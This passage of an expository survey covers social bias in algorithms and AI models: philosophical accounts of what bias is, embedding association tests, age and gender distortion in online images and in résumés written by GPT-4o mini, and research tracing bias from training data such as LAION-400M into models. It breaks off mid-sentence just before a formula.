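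Where no outside measurement of label bias exists, a researcher can still calculate how much bias would change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black people as high-risk more often than white people. A common reply was that the gap merely reflected Black defendants' higher rearrest rate and would disappear if the rates were equal.

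Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that the two groups had reoffended equally often and that police had missed some of the white reoffenders, amounting to 12% of all white defendants. To keep the analysis simple, they also assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete. The result depended on whether COMPAS had rated the missed reoffenders as high or low risk, which cannot be determined from the data. In most of the possible cases, the disparities were larger than ProPublica had reported. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to selection bias as well as biased labels.

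## Whether an accurate picture of an unequal society is biased

Suppose 88% of a country's nurses are women, and a language model completing sentences about an unnamed nurse writes "she" 88% of the time. The model's picture of the workforce is accurate, unlike the hiring files with their prejudiced labels. Online text may not match the census this closely, but even if it did, people would still disagree about whether the model is biased.

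Friedman and Nissenbaum define bias by unfairness rather than accuracy, so whether the 88% reflects bias depends on how it came about. If men and women simply prefer different work, the case resembles that of the rural hospitals, which did badly in the medical match because students ranked them low. If schools and employers steer girls into nursing and boys away from it, the case is closer to the British Nationality Act program, which accurately reproduced an unfair rule. Reasonable people disagree about what is unfair, as Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted, and they certainly disagree about this case.

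How the system uses the figure also matters. A model can tell a journalist what share of nurses are women without denying anyone an opportunity, but a recruitment tool that ranks men lower for nursing posts because of the same association does deny them opportunities.

### Two assumptions about what records show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about how records relate to people. They describe a decision using three "spaces", each a set of points with distances between them. The construct space contains what the decision-maker would ideally know, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what someone can measure, such as a score on a perseverance questionnaire. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission.

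A decision process f is fair, on their definition, if people who are truly similar for the task get similar decisions. For two small thresholds ε and ε′, and any two people x and y:

if distance(x, y) ≤ ε, then distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

The first distance is in the construct space, which nobody can see, so a college that wants to be fair has to assume something about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people changes by at most a tiny amount, say 0.01, between the construct space and the observed space. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space, so a gap between them in the records is distortion. Friedler and colleagues prove that only the first assumption can guarantee fairness between individuals. Guaranteeing non-discrimination between groups requires the second.

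Suppose applicants from group B average ten points less than applicants from group A on an entrance test. Under the first assumption, the college should treat equal scores equally. If it added ten points to every score from B, an applicant from B with 70 would overtake a more able applicant from A with 75. Under the second assumption, the test understates the ability of applicants from B by ten points, so the 70 should have been 80, and leaving it unadjusted puts the less able applicant ahead. The second assumption can also be a moral choice instead of a factual belief. A college might accept that the groups differ in preparation and still add the ten points, because it refuses to count a difference that comes from the applicants' schools.

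*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies simpler, exact versions of the two assumptions to the gap between arrests and reoffending. Analysts usually can't measure true reoffending, so they have to make an assumption about whether it differs between groups.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), a critique of this model, stresses that it defines both structural bias and non-discrimination by comparison with something unknowable. Any finding of discrimination would then depend on the assumption chosen. But researchers can sometimes partly observe the construct space. The Seattle study of drug deliveries and the estimates of speeding from mobile phones both measured behaviour without relying on police records. Such evidence can favour one assumption for drug offences and the other for violent crime.

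Neither assumption quite fits the nurses. The record is accurate, but that says nothing about why so few of them are men.

### Accurate records of past injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways injustice can affect data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when sexist managers write performance reviews, or it can shape the facts that accurate data record, as when underfunded schools affect pupils' skills. Better measurement can correct the reviews but not the effects of underfunding on those skills.

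Hellman, a legal scholar, argues that there is a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the harm worse. Suppose Amy's partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her a premium that accurately reflects this risk uses the abuse as its reason and adds a financial harm to the physical one. In a less direct case, an employer turns Aliyah down because she lacks skills that her underfunded school did not teach. The employer acts on an effect of the injustice, and Hellman holds it less responsible than the state, but the employer still chose the hiring criteria and knew the background.

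Other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, but an insurer that sets this rule for itself alone might lose customers to its competitors, so a law may have to bind them all. In a 2015 article that Hellman cites, Emily Wilson counted 42 American states with laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind. Hellman concedes that in hiring, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of their competitors.

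More data will not necessarily solve a lender's problem. Suppose employers' racial discrimination has lowered Darnell's salary, so a lender replaces income with other predictors chosen by a machine learning system. The system might select his credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination could have affected those too. Hellman thinks machine learning could find predictors with weaker ties to past injustice, but only if developers design it to do so.

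A difficulty is that lenders and employers rarely know what caused a gap. Hellman replies that they must act on the best evidence, as people do in other decisions, and that their reason to avoid compounding injustice is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused the gap. This is sensible, but it raises the disagreement about the nurses again, because someone who thinks women mostly choose nursing freely will find little injustice to compound.

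It is also unclear whether injustice is what matters. Hellman imagines Brett, a candidate for parole whose father and brother are in prison. His parole board is considering a statistic that links having criminal relatives with reoffending. Many people would hesitate to hold his family background against him even if it is bad luck rather than injustice. Hellman leaves open whether there is a similar reason not to compound misfortune.

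*Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* is more sceptical. It argues that the principle gets some of its appeal from a separate duty of proportionality, and that decisions made with algorithms would rarely violate some versions of it. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues instead from consequences that banks and others should care about their tools because inequality along lines such as race does harm. This view does not require tracing each gap to a wrong, but it seems to miss part of what troubles people about Amy, who would have a complaint even if abuse victims belonged to no recognisable social group.

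### The case for accurate prediction

Some philosophers hold that fairness is a matter of getting the evidence right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two versions of this view. Hedden requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group have the predicted trait. Because it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, Eva requires each group's average score to match its actual rate of the predicted trait, and the nurse model meets this requirement.

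Ignoring a real difference between groups can also do practical harm to the people whom equal treatment is meant to protect. In the earlier example of unequal schools, 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 625 of 1,000 from B lacked a required subject. Suppose the company offers 450 places on a course that teaches it. If it allocates places in proportion to need, A gets 200 and B gets 250. If it treats the groups as equal and gives each 225, B, the group with the worse schools, loses 25 places.

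But this argument works because the course is a benefit. If the company uses the same figures to decide whom to hire, B is worse off. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about COMPAS: wrongly rating more Black than white defendants as high-risk seems unfair if the result is prison, but not if it is helpful services. Hellman could accept the 250 places, since using the record this way reduces the earlier harm. Both sides can therefore agree that directing help requires accurate data about disadvantage, and they disagree mostly about using the data to withhold something.

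Critics also question whether accuracy is enough for fairness. Airports scan everyone's bags although passengers differ in risk, and many people think this equal treatment is what makes the procedure fair. Hu points out that unless a score is perfectly accurate, it can mean the same thing for Black and white people, or for men and women, and still mean different things for other groups those people belong to. Grant describes a poor person who would repay a loan but has trouble showing it because the available evidence mostly reflects their neighbourhood.

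Accuracy is also an incomplete defense when a system portrays people rather than selects them. Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography. According to the Stanford entry, some scholars consider such results unfair even if Black women are in fact more often involved in pornography than other women. An employment statistic about nurses is much less degrading, but the same kind of objection applies, because a true proportion does not by itself justify repeating an association to everyone who searches.

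### Whether an algorithm can itself be biased

In 2020, a program that sharpens blurry photographs turned one of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. On this view, there would be nothing wrong with a model trained on accurate data.

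*Fuck the Algorithm* answers with an example from the Toronto area, where school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Every name in the data was correct, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay. Because alphabetical order does no harm at a conference registration desk, the paper treats an algorithm as a rule for a particular task and argues that such a rule can be biased. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, although the bias is closer to what Friedman and Nissenbaum call technical bias than to a prejudice carried over from society.

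The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* considers how an ordinary rule and socially patterned data can together produce bias. A program might guess whether someone is good with computers by finding the five people in its training data who are closest to them in age and taking a majority vote. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will classify an older newcomer the same way, even though its code contains no stereotype. This pattern in the data could come from a prejudiced labeller, but it could also come from a careful random sample of a society that has left older people behind.

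Johnson compares the program with two people who offer to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. One believes that elderly people are bad with computers. The other sincerely says they are as good with computers as anyone, yet still concludes that Jan needs help. The second person may hold no hidden stereotype and may simply generalise from the people she has met, much as the program does. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit". If this is right, searching a program for a prejudiced rule is as unreliable as asking people whether they are prejudiced. Johnson compares only how the biases work and leaves open whether people and machines differ in responsibility. *Fuck the Algorithm* criticises Johnson for considering only biased datasets and so avoiding the question of whether the algorithm itself is biased.

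Johnson also uses "bias" without implying blame. Limited evidence always fits several conclusions, so any system that learns from it must lean towards some of them. Human vision, for instance, interprets scenes as if light came from above. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) contrasts this view with Thomas Kelly's account, which defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. On Kelly's account, whether the nurse model is biased would depend on which norm is applied. The model follows the norm of matching the evidence, but a tool that applied the model's association to a particular applicant could violate a norm against judging people by their sex.

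The standard used to judge accuracy may itself reflect an unequal history. A philosophy department that hires by publication record will disadvantage women, who write about 14–16% of the field's published papers but make up about a quarter of its faculty. Dropping the criterion could make it harder to identify successful academics, but success here is defined by traditional measures, which that history has shaped. Johnson concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists, because someone has to decide what the prediction should be accurate about.

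### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump made one answer to these questions a condition of selling AI to the US government. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers also may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

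The order covers only federal purchases. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. European law, by contrast, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias.

Critics of the order objected that its terms were vague, that officials would judge the content of speech, and that companies protecting their government business might change their models for everyone. The two principles can also conflict. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to, but whether either helps explain a gap in pay or employment is a factual question, so a truthful model would have to discuss the evidence.

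*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* makes a more general case against imposing a contested idea of bias on others. It argues that calling an algorithm biased in a policy setting makes moral demands on people, who are owed a justification they can reasonably accept. The paper criticizes egalitarian accounts of bias, but the same test applies to a government that treats departures from existing proportions as ideological, since that view is also contested.

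### What would count as a corrected model

All these positions allow a model to answer "88%" when asked what share of nurses are women, but they differ on what else the model may do with the figure.

A defender of accuracy would correct a story-writing model that always chooses the likelier pronoun, and so makes every nurse a woman, to write "she" 88% of the time. "We're all equal" is an assumption about ability, so it offers little guidance on pronouns, but a careers tool built on it would recommend nursing to the same share of boys and girls. Hellman's principle would allow the tool to recommend different careers to different pupils, but would count against steering a pupil because earlier pupils were steered. Under the same principle, a nursing school could still use the 88% figure to plan a recruitment drive among boys. Eidelson's approach makes scale important, so a model that writes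 stories for millions of children might need to show a larger share of male nurses than the census does, while one used by a single novelist might not.

Friedman and Nissenbaum would ask whether each use unfairly disadvantages anyone, and would expect some disagreement about the answer. Under the federal order, a company could sell an agency the 88% model or one that writes equal numbers of male and female nurses when asked to. The company would take a risk if it built in that balance without telling the user.

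## Comparing online text and images with records of society

The model in the nurse example was assumed to have an accurate picture of the workforce. To check how accurate real text and images are, researchers measure an association in them, or in a model trained on them, and compare it with an independent measurement. That measurement can be of society, such as women's share of nursing jobs in the census, or of attitudes, such as the answers to an old survey of stereotypes. Text that matches the census may just record who does which job. If the text departs from the census and agrees with the stereotype, a model trained on it may learn an inaccurate picture of society.

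### From words to numbers

Much of this research uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word. A training procedure learns each list from the words that appear near that word in text. "Nurse" and "doctor" often appear near "hospital" and "patient", so the procedure gives them similar lists. If writers also mention women more often near "nurse" than near "engineer", the list for "nurse" will be more similar to the list for "she" than the list for "engineer" is.

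Each list typically has about 300 numbers and can be treated as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The best-known way to measure bias in embeddings is based on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (Wang, Xue and Greenwald, 2019) describes how a person first presses the left key for flowers or pleasant words and the right key for insects or unpleasant words. The experimenter then swaps the pairing, so that insects share a key with pleasant words. Psychologists infer that someone who is faster with the first pairing associates flowers with pleasantness.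 They run the same test with names typical of white and Black Americans, hoping to detect associations that people would not report if asked.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

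s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size, d, compares the two lists of targets:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose there are only four names, with these invented cosines:

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
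| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Joan | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The male names average 0.15 and the female names −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90, close to the maximum of 2.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher divides the same names into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how many divisions produce a difference at least as large. Four names allow only six divisions, including the original one, so the probability can't fall below one in six. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 divisions, which makes chance much easier to rule out.

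The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the association is. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.90, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

### Human associations and occupational statistics

The detailed results first appeared in a preprint, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The researchers used ready-made embeddings, trained with a method called GloVe on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychology literature, which kept them from choosing words to suit the result.

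| Association | Effect size in people (number tested) | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 (38,797) | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 0.82 (28,108) | 1.06 |
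| Male terms with science, female terms with arts | 1.47 (83) | 1.24 |

The two tests agree on the direction of the effect in every row, but their effect sizes are not comparable. The effect size depends on variation between people in the human test and on variation between words in the embedding test. The 1.81 for careers therefore doesn't mean that the web is more sexist than the people who took the test.

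The researchers also tested the names from a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embeddings, which were trained on web text, the names that employers favoured were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, though closeness to words such as "rainbow" and "vacation" is only a loose proxy for the chance of getting an interview.

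To compare their results with facts, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored the names of 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words than to male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. So one procedure had learned both employment statistics and racial prejudice from the same text, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had outside records.

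The preprint's title had the word "necessarily" in its claim that language contains human biases, but the published title in *Science* does not include it. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since the tests covered particular collections of English text.

Other collections of text match the statistics less closely. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared embeddings from Wikipedia and news agency reports with British employment figures for 62 occupations and found a correlation of 0.57. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 81% in the American comparison and 32% in the British one. Some of the mismatch may arise because an embedding of this kind has a single list of numbers for all of a word's meanings. "Secretary", for example, was among the occupations closest to male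 words, probably because news reports mention so many secretaries of state.

### A century of text

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison over time. They measured how much closer the word for each occupation was to words for women than to words for men. In embeddings from Google News, women's relative share of each occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in this measure.

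To study the past, they used a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, learned from books and other American texts. In every decade, occupations that employed more women were closer to words for women, although the relationship was weaker than in the news text. A given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women workers in every decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, occupations on average moved closer to words for women as more women took those jobs.

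The text also had a constant slant toward men. In each decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to men's words than to women's. A correlation with the census cannot reveal this slant. If text made every job look 20 percentage points more male than it was, the jobs would keep the same order and spacing, and the correlation would still be perfect.

Garg and colleagues then compared the embeddings with attitudes. In surveys from 1977 and 1990, people had rated 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", by how strongly they associated them with men or women. The embeddings from the same decades agreed with these ratings, but only weakly. The method identifies ethnic groups by surname, so the researchers could not apply it to Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans.

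In an earlier version of the paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used a single statistical model to predict each occupation's gender association in Google News from both its actual share of women and people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. The ratings remained a strong predictor, but the actual shares no longer added anything detectable. This suggests that news text reflects what people think about a job more closely than who does it. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the two predictors overlap heavily and the raters, who were online workers, may not represent the American public. A lifetime of reading similar text may also have shaped the raters' stereotypes.

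### Whether the association test overstates bias

The words chosen for a test of bias in word embeddings can decide its result. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that the Word Embedding Association Test systematically overestimates bias. A researcher can make almost any word look gender-biased relative to another by choosing the right attribute words. Using word lists from psychology prevents deliberate selection, but those lists are short. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the original 16 names with a much longer list of baby names, male and female names differed only slightly in their association with work and family.

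The geometry of an embedding can distort the test too. Cosines are informative only if the vectors are spread out fairly evenly, and in many language models they are not. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) found that the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, was 0.997. Nearly all of its vectors point the same way, so a few dominant directions can obscure the differences in meaning.

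Ono and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the rest so that they varied about equally in every direction. They then ran ten standard association tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being statistically significant and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 were tests of racial bias. On one of these, the effect size in a GloVe embedding fell from 0.95 to 0.24, although this embedding was smaller than the one in the 2016 preprint. GPT-2 associated science with women and arts with men before the correction (an effect size of −0.54), and science with men and arts with women after it (0.81).

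The correction seems to improve GPT-2's cosines, because it raised their correlation with people's judgements of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark. So the test can understate bias as well as overstate it, and a single effect size is weak evidence. The link between male names and careers survived the correction in both of the older embeddings that Ono and colleagues tried, but they used a short list of names, and Sutton and colleagues found a smaller effect when they lengthened that list.

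Wang and colleagues argue that the test mixes explicit bias, which people express deliberately, with implicit bias, which they may not be aware of. They separated English sentences that named a racial group from sentences containing first names typical of that group. On both Wikipedia and Twitter, the sentences naming the groups were more favourable to African Americans, while those with typical names were more favourable to European Americans. An embedding trained on all of these sentences blends the two patterns.

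### The ages of women and men online

Embedding scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to say how far they are from the truth. Ages are easier to check. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined nine language models and nearly 1.4 million images and videos from YouTube, Flickr, Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. Their starting point is that working women in the United States are not systematically younger than working men, and jobs with more women do not have younger workers. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women and the median age was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

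The researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a database of English words. For each, they collected the top 100 results from Google Images in August 2020. Software cropped the faces, and three people judged the sex and age band of each. On average, the women looked younger than the men by about a third of an age band. In images from Wikipedia, the difference was about 0.7 of a band.

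Make-up or retouching might lead people to underestimate women's ages. To check, the researchers had judges rate faces of known age, and found no difference in accuracy between women's and men's faces. They also calculated celebrities' true ages in photographs from their birth dates and the dates of the pictures. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google Images. Because these are true ages, the gap reflects who becomes famous and whose pictures people publish.

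Guilbeault and colleagues compared the Google results with the workforce by matching 867 of their categories to occupations in the US census. Because official figures give separate median ages for women and men for only five broad industries, the researchers averaged the images by industry.

| Industry | Official figures, 2019–2023 | Google Images |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Men older | Men older, by more than in any official year |
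| Sales | Women older in every year | Men older, with a larger gap than in any official year |
| Natural resources and construction | Women older in two of the years | Men older, with a larger gap than in any official year |
| Production and transportation | Women older in every year | Men older |
| Services | Women older in every year | Men older |

The images exaggerated the real gap in management and reversed it in sales, production and services. The differences between industries in the images correlated only weakly with the real differences, at 0.13.

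The comparison is coarse because it covers only five industries. The image averages also weight every occupation equally, whereas an official median counts workers, so a rare job affects the image averages more than the official statistics. This could account for some of the mismatch, but it seems unlikely to explain why men appear older than women in the images for all five industries. The age gap between men and women in the images was also larger for jobs with higher status and pay, although those correlations were only about 0.1.

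A model that learned faithfully from these images would be wrong about the workforce, unlike the model in the nurse example. It would have learned how people tend to depict workers, including whom photographers choose and which pictures editors publish. Even someone who thinks a model should match the facts, whatever their history, would have to object to it, and its developers could not excuse the result by saying that it reflects society as it is.

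### The same pattern in language models

The researchers found a similar link in text using GPT-2 Large, which had learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They placed each category on a scale from female to male by comparing it with pairs of sentences such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy", and used a similar method to place it on a scale from young to old. Across the 3,495 categories, the correlation between "male" and "older" was 0.87.

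The figure of 0.87 describes how closely the two scores correlate across categories. It doesn't mean that the model portrays men as older 87% of the time, and it can't be compared directly with the census because it isn't measured in years. The cone-like geometry that Ono and colleagues found in a smaller GPT-2 may have inflated it, since one dominant direction could push both scores the same way. But Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in eight other models, including older embeddings in which this problem is much milder. The direction of the association is therefore better established than the exact figure.

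### What searching for images did to people's estimates

On 10 November 2023, Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether online images affect what people believe. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 459 finished the task. One group, chosen at random, searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, uploaded one picture for each occupation and estimated the average age of people in it. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and then estimated ages for occupations from the same list.

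People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. This figure overstates the effect of the images because participants picked their own. Someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have looked for a picture to match.

The control group, which saw no pictures of the jobs, gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations its members thought of as mostly female. The gap was 0.84 years larger in the image group, so the searches seem to have widened a gap that mostly existed already. The comparison is imperfect because the image group's gap is based on the sex of the person in each uploaded picture, while the control group's is based on participants' stated beliefs.

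The control group also gave an ideal age for a new employee in each job. They preferred younger people for jobs they associated with women, which suggests how the belief could affect hiring.

### ChatGPT's résumés

The last part of the study, in June 2024, tested GPT-4o mini, a small model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and implied age. They made 20 requests for each combination of name and occupation, which produced 34,560 résumés.

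On average, the model made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less relevant experience. The prompts contained nothing about age or experience that could justify these differences. The same tendency appeared when the researchers gave no name and asked the model to choose the applicant's sex, so the particular names did not cause it.

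Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The researchers suggest that favoring young women and older men could do harm if employers hired women into junior posts and then kept them there.

The differences in score were small. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or little more than one point over 30 years. A point could still matter to an employer who interviews only the highest scorers, as in the earlier hiring example with 500 places. But the scores are weaker evidence about real applicants, because the model was grading résumés it had written itself. An older applicant's résumé usually listed more experience, which is reasonable to reward.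 The unfairness came earlier, when the model invented less experience for women. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o mini and may behave differently.

### What the comparisons cannot show about cause

The mismatch with official figures shows that the images are not a neutral sample of the workforce, but it doesn't show what caused the distortion. Google's ranking software chose the top 100 pictures, so some of the distortion in those results could be technical bias. Women also looked younger in Wikipedia's images, which did not come from a Google search, so Google's ranking probably doesn't explain all of it. For the celebrity pictures, Guilbeault and colleagues point to hiring and the objectification of women in entertainment. They doubt that this explains the link in billions of words of general text, and suggest that the link may arise partly because men write most of Reddit and Wikipedia.

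Trends over time can also be explained in several ways. When the names of occupations moved closer to words for women after the 1950s, writers may have been recording women's entry into those jobs. Changing attitudes could also have affected both hiring and writing, or the writing itself may have encouraged women to apply. Comparing countries does not establish the cause either. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and web text in 75. The pattern reported in its title might mean that wealth strengthens stereotypes, but richer countries may also differ in who writes online and what they write about.

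The résumés ChatGPT generated resemble a pattern in online text and images, which makes that material a plausible source. But companies keep their training methods secret, and the researchers could not examine what GPT-4o mini had learned from. Its post-training could also have strengthened or weakened the pattern. Guilbeault says in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that the causal explanation is "likely complex". Finding out how much of the pattern comes from the data would require changing what a model learns from and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

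## Tracing bias from training data into models

Researchers trace a bias to its source by studying models whose training data, unlike ChatGPT's, are public. They can count the associations in the data, follow a model as it learns, or change the data and retrain the model.

### The people in LAION-400M

CLIP is a type of model that gives an image and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers, so that people can search images with words. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used several CLIP models to search a set of face photographs balanced by race and gender. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men, although nothing in a picture of a face could justify the match. They found the same stereotypes in a collection of captioned images that developers had used to train CLIP models. But they looked only for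 stereotypes that the models had already shown, so they could not determine how closely models reflect their training data in general.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people across a training collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Some of the images had disappeared, but they recovered more than 375 million. Detection software drew a box around each person it found. After discarding boxes too small to judge, the researchers had about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

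Three existing AI models then labelled the gender of the person in 3 million of these boxes, with "mixed" and "unclear" as further options. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the models largely agreed and used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest. Two people checked 648 images and found no case of the classifier confusing women with men, though it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when they thought the gender was unclear.

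A second classifier sorted people into seven racial or ethnic groups. It agreed with the human checkers only moderately, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two checkers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65. The labels therefore describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% showed people the classifier labelled white, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half showed no clear sign of race. Girrbach and colleagues also looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these images was 57% higher than in the whole collection, Black people's share was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's share was about three times as high.

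### From captions to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

To compare the data with the models, Girrbach and colleagues used more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose captions included it and that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, they requested pictures of each kind of person and calculated the share of women in the results.

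A straight line fitted to these figures predicts a model's gender bias for each word from the share of women in the data. It accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and for 63% to 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarise this as 60–70%.

This does not mean that data caused 60–70% of the bias and the algorithm caused the rest, because some of the remainder probably comes from indirect links in the data. If captions rarely mention "welder" alongside a person, but often mention "welder" with "construction" and "construction" with men, a model could still learn that welders are men. Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct links and left the indirect ones for later work. Errors in the labels could also weaken the fit. The Stable Diffusion models learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so that result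 also assumes that the two collections are similar, as the researchers expected.

One set of figures can also follow another closely and still be skewed in one direction, as in the comparison of text with the census. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with a sample of its training text. The model's proportions of men and women in each occupation closely followed those in the text, but its share of women was lower for every occupation. Whether models learn bias from their data and whether they amplify it are separate questions.

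The same test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. If a word has 100 usable images and only one shows a Southeast Asian person, one more such image would double that group's share, so the estimate is too unstable to predict anything. The researchers could still measure the link with crime because they pooled 63 words. That link makes the training data a plausible source of CLIP's results for "terrorist", but nobody has shown a word-by-word match for race as they have for gender.

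### Stereotype pairs and word counts

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at different points in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with public training data. These included ten versions of one Pythia model trained with different random seeds. The researchers added 25 models from another project that differed in their training data.

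They used two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, made up of pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence calls Italians lazy and the second calls them diligent. A language model gives every sentence a probability, and the bias score is the share of pairs in which it finds the stereotyping sentence more likely:

score = share of pairs where log P(stereotype) / length > log P(alternative) / length

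Dividing by length keeps the model from favouring a sentence just because it is shorter. By convention, 50% is neutral and anything higher shows a preference for stereotypes.

To find out whether these preferences matched the training text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often two words, u and v, appear near each other than they would by chance:

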